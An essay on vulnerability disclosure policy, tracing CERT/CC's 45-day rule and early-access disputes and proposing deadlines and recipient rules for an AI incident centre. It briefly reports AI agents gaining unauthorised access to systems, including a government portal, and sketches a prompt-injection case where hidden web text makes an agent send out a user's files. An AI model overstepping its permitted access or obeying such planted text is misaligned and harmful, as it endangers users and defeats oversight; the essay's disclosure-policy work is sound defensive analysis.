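On 3 October 2000 Shawn Hernan, who led CERT/CC's vulnerability handling team, announced a new disclosure policy on Bugtraq. From 9 October, the centre would publish every reported flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendors had patches or workarounds (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). He thought the industry was moving towards the middle ground between "immediate and complete disclosure" and "complete and utter silence" (quoted in Lemos, 2000, *CERT to disclose software flaws*). Hernan's colleague Cory Cohen called the policy a "middle-of-the-road decision" (quoted in Luening).

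The policy allowed publication before or after the deadline in some cases. CERT/CC (2000) said it would probably publish sooner if a threat was especially serious or if it had evidence that attackers were using the flaw. It would take longer over "hard" changes, such as changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. It would tell vendors its plans and negotiate other publication dates with them "when required". It refused to distribute exploit code because, in its experience, far fewer people benefited from such code than suffered from its malicious use.

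CERT/CC also explained that it had not chosen 30 days or 15 because it thought 45 was already "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organisation and a shorter one wouldn't realistically help. The people who decided this dealt with vendors every day, but their judgement doesn't show that 45 days is better than 40 or 60. A new centre can choose another number if it has reason to.

CERT/CC's current policy keeps the 45-day limit and the same grounds for moving the date. In 2000 the centre promised to publish as many flaws as its resources allowed, but it now reserves the right not to publish a report. It has also removed the question and answer about exploit code from the policy. Neither version requires staff to give written reasons for an extension or to publish how long cases take, so a reporter whose case has reached day 80 can't tell whether such a delay is rare or normal.

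### Why a date changes what a vendor does

While a flaw is secret, the vendor pays for the repair and its customers bear most of the risk. Fixing the flaw takes engineers away from other work, and the patch may break something else. The vendor loses very little by waiting if nobody outside finds out. A publication date changes this because customers will learn on a known day that the product is unsafe and that the vendor has had weeks to fix it.

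A vendor's decision to hurry depends on whether it believes the centre will publish on time. Let *C* be the extra cost of finishing the patch by the deadline, *L* the vendor's loss if the centre publishes without a patch, and *p* the probability that the centre will keep to its date. A vendor that cares only about its own costs will hurry if *pL* is greater than *C*. Suppose hurrying costs $200,000 and publication without a patch would cost the vendor $1 million. The vendor will hurry if it thinks the chance of publication on time is above 20%. If the centre has granted extensions to nine out of ten vendors who asked, that chance is about 10%, so the expected loss is $100,000 and ignoring the deadline is cheaper. Each extension may have been sensible, but together they have removed the next vendor's financial reason to hurry.

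The calculation also shows when deadlines don't work. If customers never read advisories or have no other product to switch to, *L* is small and the vendor can let the date pass. If nobody could write the patch in 45 days at any price, publishing on the deadline can still inform the public, but it can't speed up the repair.

Some vendors wouldn't act on a deadline alone. Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq, told Lemos that exploit code was sometimes necessary because a vendor wouldn't try to solve a problem without proof that someone could take advantage of it. The hacker group L0pht had mocked this attitude on its website, quoting Microsoft as calling a vulnerability "entirely theoretical" and adding that the L0pht had been "making the theoretical practical since 1992." A centre can address Levy's concern by giving the vendor the proof privately, so the public notice doesn't have to include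 it.

Individual finders were also setting their own deadlines. That same week Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian researcher, gave Microsoft 24 hours before he published a flaw in Internet Explorer. Hernan hoped that CERT/CC's policy would encourage more patience. The policy could do so only if finders, and not just vendors, believed that the centre would publish on day 45.

### Whether publication arms attackers

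Marcus Ranum, who founded an intrusion-detection software company, told the Black Hat conference in July 2000 that full disclosure was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", unskilled attackers who run programs written by others. Martin's USENIX article tried to test this claim. He compared eight flaws with exploit code published between January 1999 and August 2000 against records from Attrition, a site that collected copies of defaced web pages. He charted the average number of defacements per day in the 14 days before each flaw became public and the 28 days after.

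Defacements generally rose, though not always immediately. After two exploits for Microsoft's web software came out in June 1999, defacements spiked only slightly, twice, and the big increase came months later. Martin thought the early versions of the code had been hard to use. He may have been right, but his explanation is difficult to disprove if the rise can come either a week or several months after publication. He had also picked cases that stood out, at a time when defacements were increasing anyway, and he had no comparison group of flaws whose exploit code stayed private.

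Two of Martin's observations are harder to dismiss. In the summer of 2000, exploit code appeared for two flaws. The code worked mainly against Linux, and defacements of Linux machines then rose sharply while those of Windows NT machines fell for a time. General growth in hacking would not explain why the attackers switched targets. And when someone published exploit code for PHP-Nuke, a program for running news sites, attackers used it to post their own messages as news items, so Martin could tell which defacements came from that flaw.

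This is decent evidence against publishing exploit code, which CERT/CC had ruled out anyway. It is much weaker evidence against publishing an advisory that names the flaw and a workaround. Skilled attackers can sometimes build an attack from a short description, but that takes time, which defenders can use if the advisory tells them what to switch off.

Martin didn't conclude that secrecy was safer, pointing out that unpublished exploits circulated among hackers for up to a year and that those who held them avoided vandalism because it would draw attention. He thought a dozen such people could do far more harm in a year than a few dozen defacements would. Rauch made the same objection, that the quiet approach assumes the honest finder was the first to find the flaw. He added that exploits had often surfaced between the report to the vendor and the patch, with or without a leak, because somebody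 else had found the same flaw.

But Rauch was too optimistic about the effects of openness. He wrote in 1999 that public discussion had reduced new exploits based on buffer overflows, a common programming error, from ten a week to very few. Four of Martin's eight cases were buffer overflows, and exploits for three of them came out between November 1999 and July 2000. Rauch also cited a recent flaw in Microsoft's web server that had left millions of machines vulnerable but led to few attacks. If this was one of the June 1999 flaws, he may have been writing about the quiet weeks before the big increase that Martin found.

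In a note, the magazine's editor wrote that intruders had broken into his home systems within two hours of the publication of an exploit for Kerberos, a login system. He believed that his operating system's vendor had first heard of the flaw when the exploit was published. The vendor had a fix within four hours, which was too late. His experience is a good argument for telling the vendor first, but it doesn't justify giving the vendor unlimited time.

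A centre can best justify keeping a flaw quiet when nobody is attacking yet and a fix is close. Silence is much harder to justify when attackers already have the flaw, as in Gream's complaint, so a centre that learns of attacks should bring its publication date forward even if the vendor has no fix ready.

### The draft rules for AI incidents

AI developers have recently faced the same question. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August, while reviewing old records, and told the Australian government on 10 September in an email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. OpenAI therefore took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, admitted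 that it should have been much quicker.

The most developed proposal for a common timetable is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published it as a draft on 4 August 2026. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a precedent. People in aviation use that system to report mishaps in confidence so that others can learn from them. SAFE members would report cases in which an AI system broke into someone else's system, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report certain near misses.

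Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the draft's main deadlines. A member would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. It would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days "when appropriate", and provide an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive adds a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. A company would have to report what its agent did even if it believed the agent was working in a simulation, which rules out one likely excuse for delay.

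It is sensible to put the confidential report first. Lehane said that some governments want a deep analysis before they hear about an incident and others want to know at once, and a quick private notice followed by a fuller public one gives both what they need. The 30-day public report is the weak point. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company with an embarrassing incident could use those constraints to justify delaying the report or withholding much of it. The company would also be writing the public account of its own mistake. CERT/CC writes its advisories itself and prints the vendor's statement alongside, which serves readers better.

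SAFE's reach is uncertain too. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the best-known incidents, were not members of the alliance when the draft came out. The draft offers no formal legal protection to companies that make damaging disclosures, though an Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists SAFE as a current request for comments, so its deadlines are still proposals. Nobody yet knows whether companies would meet them.

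OpenAI has set its own disclosure deadlines. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, which relays reporting by Axios, OpenAI staff sort suspected cases of misbehaving models into three tracks. The company will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations can take longer. These deadlines are much shorter than SAFE's, but OpenAI chooses the track, so it can always give itself more time. OpenAI had reason to want a system because it had often held findings back until it could put several into one report, according to its admission quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

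### What is different about a flaw in a model

A deadline for AI flaws has to allow for problems that nobody can patch in the ordinary sense. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, discussing agents in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, says that when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have had, "there's no patch to issue", and the same model may behave differently the next time. A developer may be able to block one form of the behaviour with a filter within days, but changing the model itself could take months and might not work.

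If an AI centre copied CERT/CC's exception for "hard" changes, almost every developer could claim it by saying that retraining a model is hard, and the centre would soon have no deadline. The centre should promise to publish a notice by the deadline, whether or not the problem has been fixed. The notice can name the affected models, describe the conditions under which they fail, and give users interim precautions, such as removing an agent's access to email. ITPro reports that OpenAI's new framework lets the company publish before it has fully solved a problem, so at least one large developer accepts the principle.

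Deciding how much detail to publish is harder for AI models than for software. An attacker who reads about a programming error usually still has to work out how to exploit it, but a description of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) may be all the attacker needs. The centre should withhold working prompts, just as CERT/CC withheld exploit code, and should sometimes withhold the general technique as well. It will then face Martin's complaint about vague advisories, but the complaint has less force here because customers of a hosted model can't repair it themselves and mainly need to know which uses are unsafe.

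How a model is distributed also affects what a delay can achieve. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, so it has less need for a long embargo than a software company whose customers must install a patch. A developer that has released the model's files for download can offer a corrected version but can't alter the copies people already have. Waiting another three months would do little for people who have those copies, because they need to know about the flaw to decide whether to restrict the model or stop using it.

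Other flaws work on several developers' models. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that reporting a flaw to one developer does nothing to speed up a report to the next, and that reporters have to send the flaw to each developer themselves. It says many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* recommends that developers set up programmes to coordinate the disclosure of flaws that transfer between models, and Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a central organisation to coordinate it.

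The centre needs one publication date for all the developers. If each had its own 45 days, the first to publish would expose the others. If the centre reset the deadline whenever somebody found another affected model, the deadline might never arrive, since developers keep releasing new models. The centre should therefore test the main models for the flaw in the first few days. Any developer it adds later gets whatever time is left.

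### A rule for an AI response centre

The numbers below are judgements based on CERT/CC's limit and SAFE's draft. A centre could change them without harming the rule, as long as it does so in public and not in the middle of a case.

1. **Start.** The clock starts when the centre receives the report, and the reporter gets a receipt with the date on it. Lehane said that OpenAI alerts an organisation once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident, but nobody outside can check when a company became confident. For incidents that a company finds itself, the clock should start when its staff first record the suspicion. Flaws found by the centre's own staff or its host institution get the same clock. The SEI's researchers kept the Tor flaw from the public for far longer than 45 days.

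2. **Deadline.** The centre publishes a notice about a flaw by day 45, whether or not a fix exists, and an update by day 90. For an incident that has already happened, it follows SAFE's timetable of four business days for the confidential report and 30 days for the public one, but it writes the public report itself. If it has evidence that attackers are using a flaw, it publishes what users need to protect themselves within five business days.

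3. **Extensions.** Developers and reporters may ask for more time, but only one named official can grant it, and that official must not be handling the case. Analysts who talk to a developer every day will tend to sympathise with its difficulties. The official can add up to 30 days, once, if the developer names a specific protective measure and the date on which it will be ready. A developer added late can have a minimum of 14 days on the same terms. Any second extension needs the approval of a panel from outside the centre and can't exceed another 30 days, so the last possible date is day 105. Sponsors and governments have no vote.

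4. **Written reasons.** The official writes down who asked for the extension, why, and what the developer will do with the time. The reporter and the other developers get this on the day of the decision, and the centre prints it with the notice, leaving out only what would help an attacker. Reporters can publish on their own at any time, so the centre has to persuade them that waiting is worthwhile. Developers will also ask less often for time they can't justify in public.

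5. **Published times.** Every year the centre publishes the median and the 90th percentile of the number of days from report to notice. It also gives the share of cases that it extended.

The centre needs both the median and the 90th percentile because the median can hide a minority of long delays. If the centre publishes eight of ten reports on day 45 and two on day 300, the median is 45 days but the 90th percentile is 300. The calculation must also include cases that are still open. If the centre left out the two late reports until it published them, both figures would be 45 while those two reporters were still waiting. It can avoid this by entering each open case at its current age and marking it as unfinished.

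The centre should count the reports it declines separately and record how long it took to decline each one. A reporter who waits 40 days to hear that the centre won't take the case has lost almost the whole embargo and still has to find the developer without help.

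## Deciding who may see a report before the public

During an embargo, dozens of companies may know about a flaw. CERT/CC told the vendors and its government sponsors, and from 2001 it also told companies that paid to join a new association. Reporters objected most to telling the paying companies, although the best-documented leak came through the vendors.

### What members of the Internet Security Alliance bought

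The Electronic Industries Alliance (EIA), a federation of US trade associations, launched the Internet Security Alliance (ISA) with the SEI and CERT/CC on 19 April 2001. Its founding sponsors were ten companies, including the insurer AIG and the stock exchange Nasdaq. CERT/CC set out the terms in a fact sheet, which the US State Department's International Information Programs reprinted in *New Private-Sector Internet Security Alliance Launched* (2001). Members could search CERT/CC's database through a secure channel and exchange information with each other. They had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and would lose their membership if they broke it. They also had to let CERT/CC extract data about flaws and threats from their submissions, share it with the federal government and use it in public warnings.

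The main attraction of membership was early warning. According to *Groups*, a launch report on the news site internetnews.com, members would get warnings 45 days before anyone else. That was a maximum, since CERT/CC could publish before its 45-day limit ran out. US government agencies, which gave CERT/CC $3.5 million a year, already received detailed early warnings.

Reports of the membership price differ. *Groups* put it at $2,500 to $70,000 a year, depending on the member's revenue. Linux Today's *CERT defends vulnerability info restrictions* and eWeek's *Private Vigilance* gave a maximum of $50,000. In 2003 a critic quoted $70,000 for a sponsor, $25,000 for a full member and $3,000 for an associate. Perhaps $70,000 was always the sponsors' rate and $50,000 was the most an ordinary member paid in 2001, but that is a guess.

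The Electronic Industries Alliance collected the members' fees for the Internet Security Alliance (ISA). Linux Today corrected press reports that CERT/CC was selling subscriptions, though some journalists were still writing in 2003 that members paid CERT. The mistake is understandable, because CERT/CC explained in the fact sheet that its parent, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), would recover the cost of serving the ISA from "non-government funds" and use some of them to hire staff. It added that the members' fees covered more than CERT/CC's contribution. CERT/CC didn't bill anyone for warnings, but the SEI apparently received part of what members paid to get them.

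The fact sheet included the question of whether the SEI was using taxpayers' money to earn more from industry by favouring paying customers. CERT/CC replied that the SEI wasn't a government agency and that government funds would not pay for the new service. It also promised to keep its advisories free and to stick to its 45-day policy. CERT/CC thus addressed the use of taxpayers' money but not the preferential treatment that members were paying for.

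Elias Levy, Bugtraq's moderator, raised a more practical problem in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (2001). He wrote that any malicious hacker with a business name, a post office box and a website could, "at least in theory", pay $2,500 a year for advance notice. He conceded that most flaws became public through open sources anyway, but thought that any closed group of that kind would leak, and that larger groups would leak more.

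Payment also gives a centre an incentive to delay publication. Members pay to be warned before the public, so membership is worth less to them if the centre publishes quickly. There is no evidence that CERT/CC ever delayed an advisory for the ISA's benefit, but a reporter still waiting on day 40 would have had reason to wonder whether it had, and CERT/CC had no easy way to prove otherwise.

Jerry Brady of Guardent, a security firm that was one of the ISA's ten founding sponsors, defended CERT/CC at the launch as "kind of the Switzerland of the security industry".

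### NGSS stops reporting

Next Generation Security Software (NGSS), a British company with 11 employees, published 49 security alerts in 2002. It had also found the flaw that the Slammer worm used to disrupt corporate networks in January 2003. On 27 January, just after the worm struck, NGSS co-founder Mark Litchfield announced on Bugtraq that the company would stop sending reports to CERT/CC.

Litchfield had reported six flaws to CERT/CC that the vendor had not yet patched. He told internetnews.com, for *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT*, that the vendor then said government departments had contacted it about them. He concluded that CERT/CC had passed the reports to its sponsors. Jeffrey Carpenter, CERT/CC's manager, defended the practice and did not deny it. McWilliams (2003), in *Leaked Bug Alerts Cause a Stir*, wrote that ISA members had received NGSS's information weeks before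 the public did. Nobody has published a list of the companies that read the six reports.

Litchfield called this "a betrayal of trust" in the email, which Lemos quotes in *CERT's 'favoritism' draws fire*. He thought only the finder and the vendor should decide who else learns of a flaw. He was also annoyed that CERT/CC's partners were charging for research that NGSS gave away. And he didn't know who the recipients were, so he couldn't judge the danger for himself.

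Litchfield offered to continue under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, but CERT/CC declined, according to *Security Vendor Cuts Ties With CERT* (Fisher, 2003). He said the centre had told him its sponsors wouldn't allow it to sign. Carpenter confirmed the talks but wouldn't discuss them. If Litchfield's account is right, the sponsors had a say in what CERT/CC could promise a reporter, which is more worrying than the fees.

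NGSS had 28 advisories on hold at the time, and CERT/CC knew of six. The other 22 are a rare indication of how much a centre can lose, because reporters who leave don't usually count the reports they withhold. The public may still have got all 22 fixes, since NGSS was waiting for the vendors' patches and planned to publish the advisories itself. But NGSS gave up CERT/CC's mailing list, which reached far more administrators than an 11-person company could.

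Other companies had grown cautious too. Chris Rouland of Internet Security Systems told Lemos that his firm gave CERT/CC only two days' notice before publishing. It preferred to work with an FBI warning centre because it had "no concerns that they will predisclose". Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake said people now used CERT/CC only when a flaw needed massive coordination, and that its advisories contained less new information than they had two years earlier. He gave no figures, and early access can't be the whole explanation, because Brian Martin had already complained at the ISA's launch that CERT/CC often first heard about flaws on public lists.

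Mark Litchfield's brother David, the managing director of NGSS, said that week that perhaps they had overreacted. CERT/CC kept the arrangement. In slides from October, the ISA's director, McCurdy (2003), still described it as a joint effort with CERT/CC.

### CERT/CC's reply

Carpenter first argued that NGSS should have known who might see its report early. CERT/CC had published its disclosure policy in October 2000, more than two years earlier, after talking to vendors and letting the security community discuss it at length. The policy listed sponsors and ISA members among the possible early recipients. But the ISA didn't exist in October 2000, so the community can hardly have discussed its members' access, and CERT/CC must have added them to the policy later. Reporters who had read the original version had no particular reason to look again.

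He also said that members signed a strong non-disclosure agreement that let them use the information only to protect their own systems. This safeguard partly answers Levy. But an employee who meant to sell a warning to criminals would have signed it too, and CERT/CC could expel a member only after working out which one had leaked the warning.

His best argument was that other people depend on the operators of important systems, so it is sometimes right to warn those operators first and let them defend themselves before intruders learn of the flaw. An electricity company, for example, could disconnect a vulnerable machine before attackers knew about it. The ISA's full members included FedEx, Boeing and the payroll company Automatic Data Processing, whose failure would certainly have hurt other people.

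This argument supports warning all such operators, whether they pay or not. A hospital that didn't join the ISA needed the warning as much as one that did. Rapoza (2004), in *Shame on Those Charging for Early-Warning Systems*, accepted early notice for vendors and for the companies that run the internet's backbone, but not for anyone whose only qualification was money. He compared selling early notice to a health agency warning hospitals about an epidemic and then selling the same warning to the rich.

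Finally, Carpenter said that CERT/CC wasn't trying to make money and used sponsors' funds to support its mission. There is no reason to doubt him, but a non-profit can still depend on its funders.

### The leak of March 2003

Less than two months after NGSS left, somebody calling himself Hack4life posted three unpublished reports from CERT/CC on the Full-Disclosure mailing list. According to *CERT, Feds Consider New Reporting Process* (Fisher, 2003), two appeared on 15 March, one about the Kerberos login system and one about a timing attack on cryptographic keys. The third, about a flaw in software from Sun Microsystems and other vendors, followed the next day. The timing attack was already public, but the other two were not.

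CERT/CC had notified vendors about the Kerberos flaw on 5 March (CERT/CC, 2003), and the MIT researchers who found it had expected it to stay secret until June. The leak cut an embargo of about three months to ten days. The official advisory and a patch came out on 17 March, and the advisory on the Sun flaw followed two days later. Riley Hassell of the security firm eEye had agreed to keep the Sun flaw quiet for several weeks so that vendors could fix it, and was bewildered to see his details on a public list. One of the MIT researchers asked the list's moderator to remove their paper from the archive, but he refused.

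Shawn Hernan of CERT/CC said the leaked text came directly from messages to vendors, and estimated that about 50 vendors had access to all three reports. CERT/CC thought someone with legitimate access had leaked them, but also warned vendors that an intruder might have broken into one of their systems. Hack4life claimed to have stolen the reports from a firm that worked with CERT/CC, according to LinuxSecurity's *secret security holes released to public*. In other interviews he reportedly said he had taken them from CERT/CC's own computers.

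On 21 March he posted a CERT/CC email about a trick used by spammers (Fisher, 2003, *More CERT Documents Leaked*). He also promised to release future reports on Friday evenings, to give attackers the weekend before administrators returned to work. In June he published a report on a flaw in PDF readers. Carpenter told Fisher (2003, *Researcher Leaks CERT Bulletin*) that he still didn't know which vendor the leaks were coming from.

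CERT/CC encrypted its unpublished advisories, but encryption doesn't stop a recipient from copying the text after opening it. If CERT/CC was right about the source of the leak, a ban on paid access wouldn't have helped either, because the reports had gone to vendors, the only group whose need for them nobody disputed.

### Fifty recipients at one per cent each

Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a given report. The chance that none of *n* recipients leaks it is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

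| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 5% |
| 10 | about 10% |
| 50 | about 39% |

Nobody has measured the true rate, and 1% is only an illustration. But the calculation shows why careful selection isn't enough for a large group. For 50 recipients to be as safe as ten, each would need about a 0.2% chance of leaking instead of 1%. Assuming independence also understates the risk in one respect, because a single bad recipient can leak case after case, as Hack4life's source apparently did.

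The centre can tell 45 of the 50 vendors later, but it can't drop them, because their customers would have no patch on publication day. Suppose five vendors maintain the shared code and the other 45 only need to build the corrected version into their products. If all 50 know for 45 days, the total exposure is 2,250 recipient-days. If the 45 hear only in the last week, it falls to 5 × 45 + 45 × 7 = 540 recipient-days, the same as 12 recipients for the whole period. If the risk grows steadily with time, the chance of a leak drops from 39% to about 11%. However, the 45 vendors then have only a week to test the fix, which may be too little for some.

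### Microsoft's programme for security companies

Recipients of early reports are still sometimes suspected of leaking them. The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives makers of security software early details of flaws in Microsoft's products, so they can block attacks on customers who haven't yet installed the patch. In July 2025 Microsoft restricted the programme after attackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies through flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software. The victims included the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state and investigated whether a member of the programme had leaked the flaws.

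Microsoft has not established that a member leaked details in this case. A spokesman told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Claims Journal, that there were "multiple working theories on the cause". Microsoft had stronger suspicions in earlier cases. In 2012 it accused the Chinese company Hangzhou DPtech of breaking its non-disclosure agreement, and in 2021 it suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking flaws in its Exchange email software before a worldwide hacking campaign.

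The programme had at least a dozen Chinese members, which used to get details at least 24 hours before the public. Since 2021 Chinese law has required companies and researchers to report any flaw they find to a government ministry within 48 hours. A non-disclosure agreement is weak protection when the recipient's government can demand the information, so Carpenter's second argument would not have reassured Microsoft. Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to members in countries with such laws. At first it said they would get a general description only when the patch came out.

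Microsoft now has four published membership tiers. Members under mandatory-reporting laws get general information six hours before the monthly patches. Others can get guidance 24 hours ahead, and experienced members can get it five days ahead. Members of the fourth tier, which is by invitation only, help test the guidance. Applicants must disclose any duty to report flaws to third parties and must not make or sell attack tools. Microsoft lists its members on its website and requires them to report after each release on the protections they built.

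These rules improve on the ISA's because members must use the information to help other people, and reporters can look up who the members are. A coordination centre needs stricter rules than these, because it shares details of flaws in other companies' products, whereas Microsoft shares flaws in its own and would suffer much of the harm from a leak.

### When the recipients are rivals

A few large AI developers compete for the same customers, so early notice of a flaw in one developer's product is worth money even to a competitor that never leaks it. Suppose a tester finds that hidden text on a web page can make one developer's agent send out a user's files. A rival that learns of this three weeks before the public could advise a bank comparing the two products to ask how each agent handles web pages. It could also bring forward an advertising campaign about its own agent's safety.

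The main existing channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement that restricted sharing to member firms, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks.

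In its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum warned that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear competitive disadvantage. The agreement therefore limits recipients to nine kinds of use, which include testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents, but not sales. The brief doesn't explain how the Forum would detect a breach, and it would be hard to prove that a salesman's question came from a confidential report.

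Members also use the channel to protect their business. In April 2026 City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum about rivals that copied their models by distillation, training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. The Forum's director defended this on security grounds in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), telling a congressional subcommittee that copying transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. That is a fair concern, but it also coincides with the members' commercial interests, and an outsider can't tell how much each matters.

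Non-members of the Forum have no access to what its members share. They include Nvidia, which started the Open Secure AI Alliance, and the Emirati company G42, which joined that alliance in July (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). The Chinese developer DeepSeek is also outside the Forum, as are independent researchers, small developers and companies that build products on other people's models. The Forum said in February that it would try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". In May it was still working on this and considering how to include governments.

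There is a good case for a small group, since with six recipients and a 1% risk each, the chance of a leak is only about 6%. But the Forum selects recipients by membership, so a member whose model is safe may learn about a jailbreak while a non-member whose model is vulnerable does not. Meserole argued that strengthening existing channels would be quicker than setting up new institutions. An AI response centre could use the Forum's contacts to reach its six members, but it would still have to reach non-members itself.

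### Terms of access for an AI response centre

The centre should give early access only to those who can fix or contain the flaw. It should publish the categories of recipient in advance and apply them to every case. The times in this table are judgements, and the five-day figure comes from Microsoft's longest published lead time.

| Recipient | What it receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developers whose models the centre has found to be vulnerable | The full report, with working prompts if they need them | As soon as the centre confirms the flaw |
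| Companies that host the models and can block the attack | What they need to detect and block it | When they have something to put in place |
| Operators of critical systems that use the models | Which uses to suspend, but not how the attack works | Up to five days before publication |
| Everyone else, including sponsors and unaffected developers | The public notice | On publication |

A government department that runs an affected system counts as an operator. Other agencies wait for the public notice, and intelligence agencies need a separate rule. If the centre wants help from an outside expert, it should first tell the reporter who the expert is.

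The centre decides which developers belong in the first row by testing the main models itself, because asking each developer would mean giving the attack to all of them. It should tell each developer only about that developer's own model. A developer could still try the same prompt on a rival's public service, so the terms must also forbid using what it learns in sales or marketing. A developer that breaks the terms should stop receiving working prompts in future cases. It shouldn't be expelled altogether, because expelling a vulnerable developer would mostly hurt its users.

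Nobody should be able to buy early access to reports. Sponsors may pay for the centre's work, but their contracts should state that they get no early notice and no say in what the centre promises reporters. The centre can sell other benefits. The ISA's members also got workshops and a part in research projects, neither of which required disclosing unpatched flaws to them.

Before the centre shares a report, it should send the reporter the names of the organisations that will receive it, and update the list if it adds any. Litchfield wanted the finder and the vendor to control all further sharing. That goes too far for developers whose models are vulnerable, because a reporter with a grudge could keep the report from one of them while its users remained exposed. But a reporter should be able to refuse to let the centre share the report with the hosts, operators and experts, who can't repair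 the model.

Finally, the centre should log each time somebody opens a report, and give each recipient a copy with slightly different wording. The log can't show who forwarded a copy, but the wording of a leaked copy can show which recipient it came from. After three months, CERT/CC was still looking for the vendor responsible for a leak. When the case closes, the centre should give the reporter the log and a note of what each recipient did with the information. A recipient that didn't act on its last three early warnings probably doesn't need to receive the next one.

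## Keeping coordination apart from policing, intelligence and attack research

A coordination centre promises its reporters that it will get flaws fixed, and it can't keep that promise while helping people whose work depends on leaving them unfixed. Users of a product want a flaw patched as soon as possible. A detective who needs to read a suspect's messages, or a spy who wants to get into a foreign ministry's network, may have good reasons to want it left open, because a patch would shut them out along with everyone else.

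An agency that keeps a flaw open is betting that nobody else will find it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that somebody else does. Over a year, the chance of at least one other discovery is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. If AI tools raised the monthly chance to 10%, the yearly chance would be about 72%. Both monthly rates are invented, but an increase is plausible now that many companies run similar models over the same code.

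A police officer or regulator may also treat the report as evidence against the person or company that sent it. A separation rule is a binding limit on passing reports to staff or agencies that investigate, punish or attack, and it has to cover both problems.

### Morgus's argument for neutral response teams

Robert Morgus, then a researcher at the think tank New America, argued for such limits in Just Security about a month after the Tor Project accused Carnegie Mellon. He pointed out that response teams hold a lot of information that could help catch criminals, so the police also lose when reporters stop trusting a team and tell it less. He concluded that the FBI was making its own future investigations harder.

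The United Nations expert group that opposed using response teams for attacks also suggested that nobody should attack them. Morgus thought teams could claim that protection only if they were impartial, like the Red Cross, because a team that takes part in attacks becomes a legitimate target. CERT/CC's behaviour mattered more than most teams' because it served as the secretariat for more than 100 national teams. Morgus also doubted that secret cooperation would stay secret for long, so he advised teams to avoid any arrangement that would embarrass them if it became public.

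The argument that the police lose out should persuade even people who don't care about Tor users. But an investigator who gets a report benefits this month, while the loss comes years later and mostly hurts other investigators. Individual agents therefore have little reason to hold back, and a centre can't rely on agencies' self-interest to protect its reputation.

Morgus had recently written a report with Isabel Skierka, Mirko Hohmann and Tim Maurer for New America and the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin. They recommended that governments not put response teams under the control of police or intelligence agencies. They also said that teams and police should publish the terms on which they cooperate, including what kinds of information they exchange and in which direction. Finally, they recommended that each team clarify its mandate, so that reporters know whether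 it still puts repairing damage first or also helps to hunt criminals. In the article, Morgus added that CERT/CC had to decide whether it was a second national team for the United States or more like a private team with a global role.

### The case for working with the police

There is a good case for cooperating with the police, and Morgus did not object to cooperation as such. When a criminal gang encrypts a hospital's files, the hospital wants its machines back, but it also wants someone to stop the gang from attacking other hospitals. A response team can help by telling the police which servers the attackers used. In some industries the police hear about attacks first, which makes them an important source of reports for the team.

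Many national teams are already part of police, intelligence or national security bodies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, and Canada's equivalent is also part of a signals intelligence agency. Such a team can learn from secret intelligence that an attack is coming and warn the victim. Intelligence agencies also do other defensive work. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, joined CISA and three foreign teams in writing guidance for organisations that receive reports of flaws from researchers, as Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* mentions.

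Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, is a closer comparison for an AI centre. Its interim director used to be GCHQ's chief AI officer. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the institute routinely finds flaws that other agencies overlook, and OpenAI and Anthropic credited it with finding several in their documents for recent models. The director's intelligence background hasn't stopped the two companies from cooperating with the institute. But both are large companies that gain from being seen to cooperate, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a lone researcher would act after finding something a spy agency would want.

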